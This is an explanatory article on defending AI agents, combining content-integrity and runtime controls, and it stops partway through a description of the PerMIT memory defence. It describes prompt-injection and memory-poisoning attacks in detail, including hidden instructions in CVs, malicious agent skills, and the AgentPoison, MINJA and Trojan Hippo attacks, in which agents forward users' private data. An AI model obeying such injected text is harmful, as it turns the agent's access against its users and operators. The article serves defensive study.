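# Defence in depth for AI agents: combining runtime controls with content-integrity controls

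## How agents are attacked and what defence in depth means

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. An ordinary chatbot can only write an answer to a question about next week's weather, but an agent can fetch the forecast, put it into a spreadsheet and email the file to a colleague. For this kind of work, it needs access to mailboxes, files, calendars and sometimes money. It also has to read a lot of text, such as web pages, incoming messages and shared documents, from people who have no authority over the agent. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent has some chance of steering what it does with its access.

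Defence in depth means protecting one thing with several controls, so that the failure of one is not enough to cause harm. For agents, the controls fall into two families. Content-integrity controls check where the content entering an agent's context (the text the model works from) or memory came from, whether it has been altered, or whether it can be trusted. Runtime controls, also called execution-time controls, check or limit the actions an agent proposes or performs. Where each family can act depends on how the agent's loop runs.

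### One turn of the loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step the loop in agents like OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. In the paper's example, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. One turn, slightly condensed, goes as follows.

1. An event arrives. Usually it is a message from the user, but a timer or another program can also start a turn. A gateway checks whether the sender may talk to the agent at all.
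2. The runtime, which is the ordinary program around the model, assembles the context. It puts together standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the history of the session, relevant items from long-term memory (here, the user's location) and the new request.
3. The runtime sends this context to the model, and the model generates text.
4. If the text has the form of a tool call, meaning the name of a tool with its arguments, the runtime parses it. So far the action is only a proposal.
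5. The runtime runs the tool, in this case a request to a weather service.
6. The runtime appends the tool's result to the context and calls the model again. Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the model signals that the task is complete or the loop reaches its limit.
7. The runtime sends a reply to the user. At this point, or earlier in the turn, the agent may also store something for later sessions.

Most outside text enters at step 6, because a tool result can be a web page or an email that anyone could have written. Some enters at step 2, because third parties write many of the tool descriptions and a memory item may contain outside text that the agent saved earlier. The agent affects the outside world mainly at step 5, when a tool sends, deletes, buys or publishes something, and to a lesser degree at step 7, when it replies. A stored memory is both an effect of the current turn and an input to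 later ones.

The gateway at step 1 checks who is talking to the agent. It does not check the web page at step 6, which an authorised user asked the agent to read. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, trusted and untrusted text shared one context, and the output of one tool could influence how the agent used the next.

### Why instructions and data run together

Sharing a context matters more because the model cannot reliably tell its instructions from the material it is supposed to work on. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, by comparing the model with a database. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form, and a carelessly written application passes them to the database as commands. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised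 queries, which send the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine will not run the input as an instruction, whatever it contains.

A language model has no such second channel. It receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token from everything so far. The operator's rules and the stranger's web page are both earlier parts of that sequence. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, or put markers around outside text, and both measures reduce the risk. But as David C puts it, they overlay a distinction on a technology that does not have one. Security rules that a developer writes into the agent's standing instructions have the same weakness, because only the model applies them and later text in the context can override them.

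David C therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. He concludes that designers should assume the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix the problem the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says it is not the kind of technical problem one solves and moves on from. These are expert judgements about current models, not proofs, and a different architecture might change them. For now, designers have to plan for a model that will sometimes follow instructions it should ignore.

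### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. In direct injection, the attacker types this text to the model. For example, a shop might tell its chatbot to discuss only the shop's products. A customer then types that the rule no longer applies and asks for a limerick about cats. The injection succeeds if the chatbot writes the limerick.

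Indirect injection reaches the model through material it reads during a task. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate never accesses the recruiter's system, and the recruiter has no reason to suspect anything because the line isn't visible on the page. This kind of injection is more worrying for agents because most of what they do is read other people's material.

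Memory poisoning is planting or altering stored content so that it misleads the agent in later work. In a harmless case, a recipe page contains the sentence "this reader prefers all quantities in cups", the agent saves it as a fact about its user, and three weeks later it writes a shopping list in cups for someone who measures by weight. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a serious case, in which a document from a routine web search corrupts long-term memory and changes the agent's behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly in either session. Injected text can also persist without the agent deliberately saving it as a fact. Many agents summarise their context when it grows too long, and Pirch and colleagues point out that injected text can survive this step, as can the results of an accidental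 tool error.

### How common the attacks are, and how often they work

In a study published in April 2026, Google researchers searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive that adds two to three billion pages at a time. They found that malicious prompt injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, or attempts by site owners to guide AI summaries or keep agents away. A small number aimed to steal data or delete files, and those were crude.

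In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) counted injections rather than measuring a relative rise. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 known phrases, reviewed the matches, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in a million. At that rate, an agent that read a thousand random pages a day would meet one roughly every four months, though agents do not read pages at random. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts, and site operators had placed about 80% of the injections. The most common template was a request for the model to return random numbers.

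Both teams searched for familiar wording, so they will have missed injections with unusual phrasing. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and contains no private email or internal company documents, where an attacker targeting a particular victim would more likely put an injection. The counts are best read as a lower bound for the open web and weak evidence about targeted attacks.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether such text works. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. Across 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, with headings and comments marked as such, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. An attack success rate applies only to the attacks and set-up tested, and most of these attacks were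 crude texts that nobody had tuned against the models.

Even a low attack success rate can be too high. The software developer Simon Willison argued in January 2025 that a filter which catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because an attacker looks for the remaining 1% and needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.01$, that chance is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating one failed text may achieve nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure should succeed more often than the formula implies. Willison's conclusion holds only if there is no other defence behind the filter.

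### Where defence in depth comes from

In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, agency historian Thomas Wellock traces the term "defence in depth" to the First World War, when the French and German armies built deep systems of connected trenches so that an enemy who took the front line had not yet broken through. In the 1940s, engineers at the Hanford plutonium reactors borrowed the idea as "lines of defense", which included sealed fuel, shielding walls, backup cooling and a backup to the backup shutdown system. The present term seems to have entered nuclear work at Hanford in 1958, and in 1965 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress. Computer security also adopted the term, and a brochure that the US military's Joint Staff issued in 2000 compares a well-defended network to a medieval castle, where builders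 kept adding barriers and gave the defenders ways to fight back.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) sets out the nuclear version in more detail. It has five levels, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails: prevent abnormal operation, detect and control it, control accidents that the designers foresaw, manage severe accidents, and respond off-site to a release of radioactive material. Prevention has priority because a plant behaves less predictably once it has left its normal state. The document also rules out continuing to operate without one level on the grounds that the others are still in place.

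Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) observe in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that "defence in depth" has not had one consistent definition, even within nuclear regulation. Somebody who claims that an agent has several layers of defence might mean any of three different things.

Duplicating one check is a weak form of defence in depth against attacks. If a fixed filter lets a text through once, an identical filter will let it through again. A second pump is valuable in a reactor because pumps break down at random and seldom together, but attacks are not random. The Joint Staff brochure warned that using the same method on successive barriers may fail against varied attacks. The IAEA lists duplication separately from diversity, which is its remedy for design or manufacturing faults that disable several components at once.

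A defence can also run different checks on the same event, such as a phrase filter and a second language model that both examine an incoming web page. An attack then has to get past both, which helps to the extent that they miss different attacks, though how much their misses differ has to be measured.

The levels in the nuclear scheme, by contrast, are checks at different stages. For an agent with access to email, a screen on incoming messages is meant to keep an injection from reaching the model. A rule that mail may go only to existing contacts limits the damage if one gets through. A log that raises an alarm after a run of refused tool calls helps to detect the attempt. David C recommends watching for such runs because attackers often need several tries. A clean copy of the agent's memory lets the owner recover. Five filters on incoming messages would all belong to the first stage, leaving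 no protection if all five failed.

### Two families of control, two kinds of check

Content-integrity controls belong at the points where text comes in. They can examine a tool result before the runtime appends it at step 6, a stored item before it returns to the context at step 2, or a new memory before the agent saves it. Execution-time controls sit mainly between steps 4 and 5, after the model has proposed an action and before the tool runs, and can also confine the tool while it runs. *Defensive Information Warfare*, an early text on protecting government computer systems, already called for both kinds of control, in the form of real-time intrusion detection and ways to verify that data are unaltered and come from their stated source.

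Either family of controls can use deterministic checks or LLM judges. A deterministic check applies fixed rules, gives the same verdict on the same input and uses no language model. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to decide whether content or an action is safe. Google needed both to scan the web for prompt injections. Pattern matching found candidate pages, but most of the raw matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection. Google's language model, Gemini, then judged whether the suspicious text fitted the page around it, and people reviewed the results. Similarly, fewer than half of the 27,860 phrase matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl were real injections.

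A language model acting as a judge can weigh context, which a list of phrases cannot, but it also has to read the attacker's text and is no better than any other language model at keeping instructions and data apart. David C favours deterministic safeguards for constraining what the system can do, but he is wary of fixed rules that block known bad phrases in content, since there are endless ways to reword an attack. A rule about actions can compare the recipient of an email with a list of permitted addresses, and no wording in a web page changes that comparison. However, the rule will also let a false message through to a permitted address.

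## Checking content as it enters the agent

An agent that handles a company's incoming mail might receive a courier's notice saying that a parcel is at the depot and a fee of 40 euros is due. Somebody may have altered the notice on its way, or somebody other than the courier may have sent it. It may contain an instruction that no courier has the authority to give, such as to forward other messages. The fee may also simply be wrong. People use "integrity" for all four problems. Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* defines it as a guarantee that nobody modifies data without authorisation and, in the next sentence, as a question of whether information is accurate.

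Each problem needs its own check. A hash can show that the notice has changed, and a digital signature can also show whose key signed it. The user and the operator have the authority to decide whether the agent may follow instructions in the notice. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) require every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, though a user can delegate some authority, for instance by asking the agent to follow a recipe. Filters, marks around outside text and special training are meant to stop the agent from following unauthorised instructions. To check whether the fee is right, the agent has to compare it with an independent source, such as the courier's price list.

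A validly signed notice can therefore be hostile or false. If the courier's system signs every notice and copies in a "note from the sender", anyone who posts a parcel can put an injection in that note. The injection will arrive under a genuine signature, as will a fee that a clerk mistyped. Schneier on Security lists real cases of trusted sources supplying malicious or incorrect data. In 2020, Russian hackers compromised SolarWinds' software packaging process, and 18,000 customers received malicious code from their usual supplier. On Boeing's 737 MAX, faulty sensor data caused a flight-control system to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, which led to a fatal crash.

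### Deciding which sources may enter

An admission rule acts before the agent reads anything. It might be a list of sites the agent may open, senders whose mail it may read or tools it may load. The rule blocks everything else, so it doesn't need to detect attacks. The user will probably notice if the list is too short, because the agent will fail to find something, but a list that is too long lets hostile text in without raising an alarm.

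A list of approved sources is also coarse, because strangers write some of the text on approved sites. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) placed injections in the product names of a simulated shop, a realistic location because marketplace sellers write those names. A rule that approves the whole shop would admit all of these injections.

Checking content on entry matters even more for tools, because a tool brings code as well as text. Qu and colleagues note that OpenClaw's users install third-party skills (add-ons that extend what the agent can do) themselves, often with no central review. In a campaign known as ClawHavoc, attackers planted over 1,000 malicious skills on ClawHub, a registry for these add-ons, to steal credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. A rule that admits any skill listed on the registry would have admitted these too. A separate audit of 42,447 skills found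 at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them, though vulnerabilities are usually mistakes rather than attacks.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint. A receiver who already has the correct hash can recompute it to check whether the file has changed. If the hash is sent with the file, an attacker who alters the file can also replace the hash. A signature solves this problem. The sender computes it from the file with a private key, and the receiver checks it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these characters, but that person may not have written them and may have stolen the key.

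RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* recommends connections in which both sides prove their identity, along with integrity checks on data and on the model's own weights. These recommendations draw mostly on vendors' advice rather than test results. They also protect the connection more than the content sent over it. For example, a secure connection to a website shows which site delivered a page, but not who wrote the comments on it.

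The runtime could use hashes to check tool descriptions. When the operator approves a tool, the runtime stores a hash of its description. Each time it assembles the context, it recomputes the hash and withholds the tool if the two differ. This blocks descriptions that were changed after approval, but not those that were hostile from the start. Chu describes a case of the second kind, in which a server offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting agents to tools) and hides instructions in their descriptions. Harmless updates will also trigger the check, and an operator who has to reapprove each one may soon stop reading them.

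### Filters that look for injected instructions

Many agents have to read text from sources that nobody has approved in advance. A filter examines that text for injected instructions. Some filters are LLM judges, and others are classifiers, small models that developers train on labelled examples. A classifier scores each text and flags those that score above a threshold the operator chooses.

PromptArmor (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM judge and removes part of the content instead of rejecting all of it.

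1. The runtime sends a tool result to a guardrail model and asks whether it contains an injected prompt.
2. If the answer is yes, the guardrail model copies out the injected text.
3. Ordinary code looks for the copied words in the original, allowing any characters between them, because the copy often differs in spacing or punctuation.
4. The code deletes the matching passage and passes the rest to the agent.

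Shi and colleagues tested the filter on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted injections. Without a defence, attacks on an agent running on GPT-4.1 succeeded in 55% of 629 scenarios. When GPT-4.1 was also the guardrail model, none succeeded. The filter wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean tool results and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones. The agent also completed more user tasks under attack, 72% compared with 64% without the filter, because it could carry on with the cleaned text. The filter did much worse with GPT-3.5 as the guardrail model, wrongly flagging 11% of clean results and missing 16% of contaminated ones.

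These results did not carry over to other tasks. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a platform with injections closer to what a fraudster might want, such as phishing links, advertisements and false claims that a subscription has expired. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) reports that the plainest version of these attacks succeeded against PromptArmor 48% of the time on two question-answering datasets, likely because a notice about an expired subscription reads as content rather than as a command.

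*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports the newest large test. Most of the injections came from live websites, and each attacked page was paired with a clean copy. The table gives results for pages in HTML form. The catch rates are approximate, calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm figures and the fact that half of the test pages contain an injection.

| Filter | Injected pages caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
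|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | about 98% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | about 98% | 1.4% |

Among the general models, a higher catch rate mostly came with more false alarms. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for a quarter or more of the pages. Its false-alarm rate on HTML is 6.5% ignoring refusals and 23.6% counting them as flags. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small classifier, has the best figures, but Chen and colleagues trained it on other pages from the same benchmark. Its false-alarm rate was already 7.4% when it received the test pages as Markdown, a simpler text format.

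Liu's results are a reason to expect such a classifier to do worse elsewhere. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with no attacks, so every output was harmless. Liu then ran fifteen detectors on the outputs, and their false-alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90%. One detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to an output containing only a notice that a password had been updated. It flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, which would have stopped 60% of the tasks, because the agent reads three or four outputs per task on average and a single flag stops the task.

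On a test set with added injections, PIGuard caught just under three quarters of the injections at its default threshold but also flagged a fifth of the clean outputs. When Liu tightened the threshold until false alarms fell to 1%, it caught only 2.1% of the injections. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 95% on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code whose format appeared in 1,116 of its training inputs. A Horizon-Labs detector trained on agent-style inputs caught 82% on AgentDojo and all the injections on τ-bench, but only 38% on BIPIA. Liu concludes that a detector works on text whose form resembles its training data. Liu set each threshold on the test data and used fixed attacks, so a deployed detector would probably catch fewer injections, especially if attackers adapt to it.

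Words typical of injections trigger some false alarms. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the filter does with the flagged text. Blocking it can stop the whole task, while removing it lets the task continue, possibly with information missing. If a colleague writes "please send Anna the contract by Friday" and the filter deletes the sentence as an injected instruction, the agent's summary of the email will leave out its main point. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) tested a related method, in which a model parses tool results and removes suspected triggers, and found that the extra processing caused more mistakes when there was no attack.

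A filter can help even when it runs on the same model as the agent. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models two separate tests, one to classify a page and one to carry out a task on it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, it flagged that injection in the classification test. Recognising an attack evidently doesn't stop a model from following it, so something outside the agent's task has to act on the classification.

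No filter for instructions can be expected to catch harmful text that contains none. Geng and colleagues note that when the attacker wants the agent to do the same task as the user but with a different answer, the injection reduces to disinformation. A false statement in a document is enough. Qu and colleagues describe a related problem, in which text sways the agent's judgement without being relevant to it. Let $J(q,d)$ be the agent's decision on a user's request $q$ after reading a document $d$, and let $\delta$ be an addition that does not change the correct answer. They require that

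$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d),$$

where $\oplus$ means that the document now includes the addition. An agent that reviews papers violates this if it gives a higher score to a paper that calls itself the best work in its field. They consider this the hardest of their requirements to enforce, because the agent has to read the document in order to judge it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In an invented example, an agent reads 10,000 documents, 10 of them hostile, and its filter catches 90% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The filter will catch 9 hostile documents and miss one. It will also flag about 100 harmless documents, so only about one in twelve of the flagged documents will be hostile.

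In general, if a share $r$ of documents is hostile, the filter catches a share $c$ of those and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the chance that a flagged document is hostile is

$$\frac{cr}{cr + f(1-r)}.$$

If injections were as rare as Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, about 8 pages in a million, only about one in 1,400 of the same filter's flags would be correct. At GPT-6 Astra's false-alarm rate on HTML, the 10,000 documents would produce about 1,430 false alarms instead of 100. That rate may overstate false alarms in ordinary browsing, because the clean pages in BrowseSafe++ are copies of pages that had attracted an injection and may contain more instruction-like text than most.

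In the invented example, if the filter blocks every document it flags, the agent loses 100 harmless ones. If a person reviews the flagged documents instead, they have to read 109 to find the 9 harmful ones, and may well start to skim. Either way, the harmful document that the filter missed reaches the model.

BrowseSafe++ gives some indication of how often a classifier's flags are right in real use. Chen and colleagues started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. They took the roughly 603,000 pages that a classifier had flagged and added a sample of pages that matched suspicious phrases, which gave them about 1.09 million pages after removing duplicates. Three language models then voted twice on each page, and the team kept the 58,036 pages that received at least four of the six votes. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, only about one in ten of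 its flags would have been right. This estimate is rough because the votes came from language models.

### Marking untrusted text

Marking keeps all the content and tells the model that it comes from outside. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the document and tells the model not to obey anything between them. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so the courier's notice would begin "your^parcel^is^at^the^depot". Encoding converts the whole document into a format such as base64, which writes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Capable models can read the encoded text without help.

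Hines and colleagues tested delimiters, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, delimiters cut the attack success rate from around 60% to about 30%, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well. Hines and colleagues recommended against relying on delimiters because an attacker who learns the symbols can insert them too.

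Later results support the advice about delimiters. When Shi and colleagues tried them with GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, attack success fell only from 54.5% to 51.5%. Repeating the user's request in the prompt lowered it to 29.9%. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports on a version of Hines and colleagues' marking method that inserts a special token every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. It worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of typical trigger phrases. If that is the explanation, the marks may do less to help the model identify where the text came from than Hines and colleagues intended, and attacks with unfamiliar wording might still succeed. *Semantic Overlays* extends this work with annotations that are not tokens in the text.

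Marking doesn't block anything by itself. When it fails, the model follows the injection and no alert is raised. The agent may also ignore text that the user wanted it to follow, like the recipe, if the runtime marks that text.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can also train the model to treat sources differently, so that it depends less on a warning in the prompt. Shi and colleagues summarise the early methods. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to put the user's instructions above any it finds in retrieved content. StruQ, also from 2024, trains the model on examples with and without injections so that it follows the intended instruction. SecAlign goes further by training the model to prefer legitimate instructions over injected ones. Researchers now often compare new defences with its successor, Meta-SecAlign, as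 in *SecOPD* (2026), which is designed to resist attackers who adapt to the defence.

Training can work where a filter does poorly. On the two datasets where PromptArmor let 48% of attacks through, *Semantic Overlays* cites attack success rates of 2% and 5% for Meta-SecAlign under the same kind of attack. The comparison is rough because different teams ran the tests, but the gap is large.

This training makes models worse at ordinary tasks, though researchers disagree about how much. Shi and colleagues left SecAlign out of their comparison because it performed poorly on AgentDojo even without attacks. Geng and colleagues found that Meta-SecAlign lowered task accuracy from 82.5% to 68.5%. *Semantic Overlays* could not reproduce that drop, measuring 79.0% with Meta-SecAlign and 73.5% for a model without this training. On another benchmark, however, it found a drop from 91.3% to 78.7%. *SecOPD*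 examined 46 maths problems that the undefended model had solved and the trained model got wrong. In 20 of them, the trained model's final answer had switched to an unrelated problem, and only four were errors of reasoning.

Like marking, training does not block or remove any content. A trained model raises no alert whether it ignores an injection or follows it, so the operator learns about the attack only if another control detects what the agent does next.

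## Protecting what the agent remembers

Suppose a user asks their agent to find a dentist's phone number. The agent finds one on a web page and saves it. Six months later, the user asks it to text the dentist that they will be late, and the agent takes the number from memory. Any filter on incoming text ran when the agent first read the page. Now the number comes from the agent's own memory, where it is stored alongside things the user actually said.

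*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes memory as two operations. Before session $t$, the agent retrieves

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t),$$

the part of its memory $M_{t-1}$ that matches the user's request $x_t$. After the session, it updates the memory to

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t),$$

where $\tau_t$ is the record of the session, including tool results. A poisoned tool result can enter memory through $\tau_t$ and return in the retrieved content of a later session. If it changes what the agent does there, the record of that session also goes into memory, so one poisoned result can lead to several poisoned entries.

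The planted text therefore doesn't have to work on the day it arrives. The defender also gets a second chance, because a control can act both when the agent writes an entry and when it retrieves one (Karunanidhi, 2026, *Utility Under Attack*). By the time the agent retrieves it, however, an entry may have lost its source. Memory systems shorten and merge what they store, and "a website gives this number for the dentist" can easily become "this is the dentist's number". *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents' notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. Editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less.

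### From writing to deletion

Lin and colleagues divide the life of a memory into six phases: writing, storage, retrieval, execution, sharing, and forgetting or rollback. Execution-time controls apply in the execution phase, when the memory influences what the agent does. Each of the other five phases allows a check on the memory itself.

When an agent writes to memory, the runtime can record where the entry came from and check whether that source is allowed to write there. It can also screen the text or have a person approve it, as the VerificAgent system does. In the dentist example, the runtime would store the web address with the number and label the number untrusted.

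Hashes can reveal changes made to stored memories outside the normal write process, and a log can show how an entry developed. It is harder to keep the source attached when the agent merges entries. In the ShadowMerge attack, which exploits merging, the attacker uses ordinary interactions to introduce claims that conflict with genuine ones. The memory system stores the two so close together that the agent is likely to retrieve both. MemLineage and Louck's origin-bound memory are designed to preserve an entry's origin through changes such as merging.

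When the agent retrieves memories, the runtime can rank entries by trust, compare them with each other, or withhold those that no longer apply. These are the last checks before the model reads an entry. One study in the survey found that a sufficiently prominent memory could override the user's explicit instruction and determine which tools the agent called.

If several users share a store, the runtime has to check who may read each entry. In experiments with synthetic users, the MemLeak study traced leaks between users to searches over a shared pool of entries. Giving each user a separate store stopped the leaks, as did checking who owned each entry, either during the search or on the results.

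Deleting a memory entry may leave its content in summaries, search indexes and other agents' copies. Complete deletion requires a record of everything derived from the entry.

### How well memory poisoning works

The main studies give the attacker different kinds of access, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assume the most about the attacker. Their attacker can add records to part of the agent's memory or knowledge base, for example by editing Wikipedia pages that feed it. The attacker also knows the embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can find similar entries, although the attack transferred to other embedding models too. The attack works only when the user's request contains a particular trigger phrase. The team tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent,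 poisoning less than 0.1% of their stored records. The abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, but the introduction gives 82% for retrieving a planted record and 63% for the whole attack. The abstract's figure may therefore describe retrieval rather than completed attacks.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user who can only send requests and read the answers. The attacker words the requests so that the agent itself writes misleading records, such as a note that one patient's data are now under another patient's number. When the victim asks about a prescription, the agent retrieves those records as examples and looks up the wrong patient. Across shopping, health-records and question-answering agents, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the planted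 records produced the intended false reasoning 76.8% of the time. The attack relies on all users sharing one memory. If users have separate memories, the attacker has to get into the victim's account first.

A 2026 successor, InjecMEM, needs only one interaction with the agent. Lin and colleagues report that it succeeded in 35.6% of cases overall and in 76.6% of those where the agent retrieved the planted entry, which implies that the agent retrieved the entry a little less than half the time.

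Private memory does not help if the agent itself reads the attacker's text. In Trojan Hippo, a 2026 benchmark summarised in *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sends the user an email containing a hidden instruction, which the agent reads and stores. When the user later discusses a sensitive subject such as their health or taxes, the agent forwards what they wrote to the attacker. Without a defence, attack success reached 85–100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini, and it did not fall when up to 100 harmless sessions separated the email from the sensitive conversation. But when Jiang and colleagues ran the benchmark, they recorded no successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, even without a defence.

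### A guard at the memory store

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, includes memory poisoning in its list of the main risks to agents. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes OWASP's free reference defence against memory poisoning, a program that sits between an agent and its memory and screens every read and write.

The guard keeps hashes of entries that should never change, such as standing instructions, and flags any that no longer match. Other detectors look for typical injection phrases, passwords and personal data, attempts to change protected entries, and entries of unusual size. A policy file sets whether the guard allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks each kind of finding. The guard also logs its decisions and takes snapshots so the operator can restore the memory to an earlier state.

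The hash check is the most dependable part, because an attacker who knows about it still can't alter a protected entry without changing its hash. However, it applies only to entries meant to stay fixed. Most of what an agent learns about its user changes over time, so the other detectors have to protect it.

The project tested the detectors on 40 attacks and 15 harmless samples. The detectors caught 37 of the 40 attacks, a recall of 92.5%, and raised no false alarms. The median check took 59 microseconds. Two of the missed attacks were access keys slightly longer than the detector's pattern allowed, and the third was an entry just below the size limit. The project's leader, Vaishnavi Gudur, says an additional check, for sudden growth, would catch the third in real use.

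Fifteen harmless samples are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. If the true rate were 18%, a test of this size would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. The set of 40 attacks is also small. Its results are compatible with a true recall of about 80% to 98%, and that range holds only for similar attacks. The project selected the attacks by hand to represent four categories that its own detectors cover. None came from an attacker who had read the rules, although the rules are public. Help Net Security notes that simple re-encoding can defeat some of the pattern matching. Gudur calls the detectors a first layer, and tests with adaptive attacks were still being planned. The results also predate version 0.3.1, which was released in August 2026.

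Karunanidhi ran a larger test on Aegis, a different memory layer with similar detectors. Aegis's fixed rules for injected instructions caught none of 250 indirect injections from a public benchmark. Its detector for leaked secrets caught 62% of them, but only because those attacks contained text that looked like passwords. Adding a language model check raised the total to 83%.

### Comparing memories with each other

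A-MemGuard, a 2025 defence that Lin and colleagues describe, retrieves several memories related to the request and has the model reason from each one separately. If one leads to a different conclusion from the rest, A-MemGuard treats the disagreement as a sign of poisoning, so it can catch an entry that looks harmless on its own. When it detects an attack, it saves a lesson to help it recognise similar ones.

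Jiang and colleagues built their own version of A-MemGuard and ran it on Trojan Hippo. For comparison, they tested an auditor, a language model that checks each retrieved record separately. Both defences discard the records they flag. The table shows attack success rates for agents that store passages of text and retrieve the most similar ones.

| Agent's model | No defence | A-MemGuard | Separate auditor |
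|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 60% | 55% | 0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 35% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 15% | 5% |

The small increases on GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 mean little, since one attack in 20 changes the rate by five percentage points. The original A-MemGuard might do better than this version, which comes from the developers of a competing defence. Trojan Hippo may also favour the auditor, because its planted entries contain instructions that a language model can recognise without comparing them with anything.

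Comparing memories works only if the agent has enough genuine ones on the same subject. If it has saved a dentist's number only once, it has nothing to compare that number with. An attacker may also be able to plant most of the memories on a subject. Discussing a related defence, Chen, Xiang and colleagues argue that their attack can ensure that every record the agent retrieves is poisoned.

### Confirming stored values before use

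PerMIT, the defence that Jiang and colleagues propose, hides untrusted memory from the model that plans and calls tools until someone has confirmed the exact text, rather than trying to recognise poisoned memories. Text counts as trusted only if the user typed it or someone approved it in this way. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted memory.

1. The user types a request to email Dr Lee's number to their sister and gives her address.
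2. The planning model asks the second model to find the number. It receives only a handle, a label that stands for the result without revealing it.
3. The planning model calls the email tool with the sister's address and the handle. The address passes because the user typed it.
4. The handle triggers the gate, which displays the exact text behind it, its source and the user's request. The person or model at the gate, called the verifier, accepts or rejects it.
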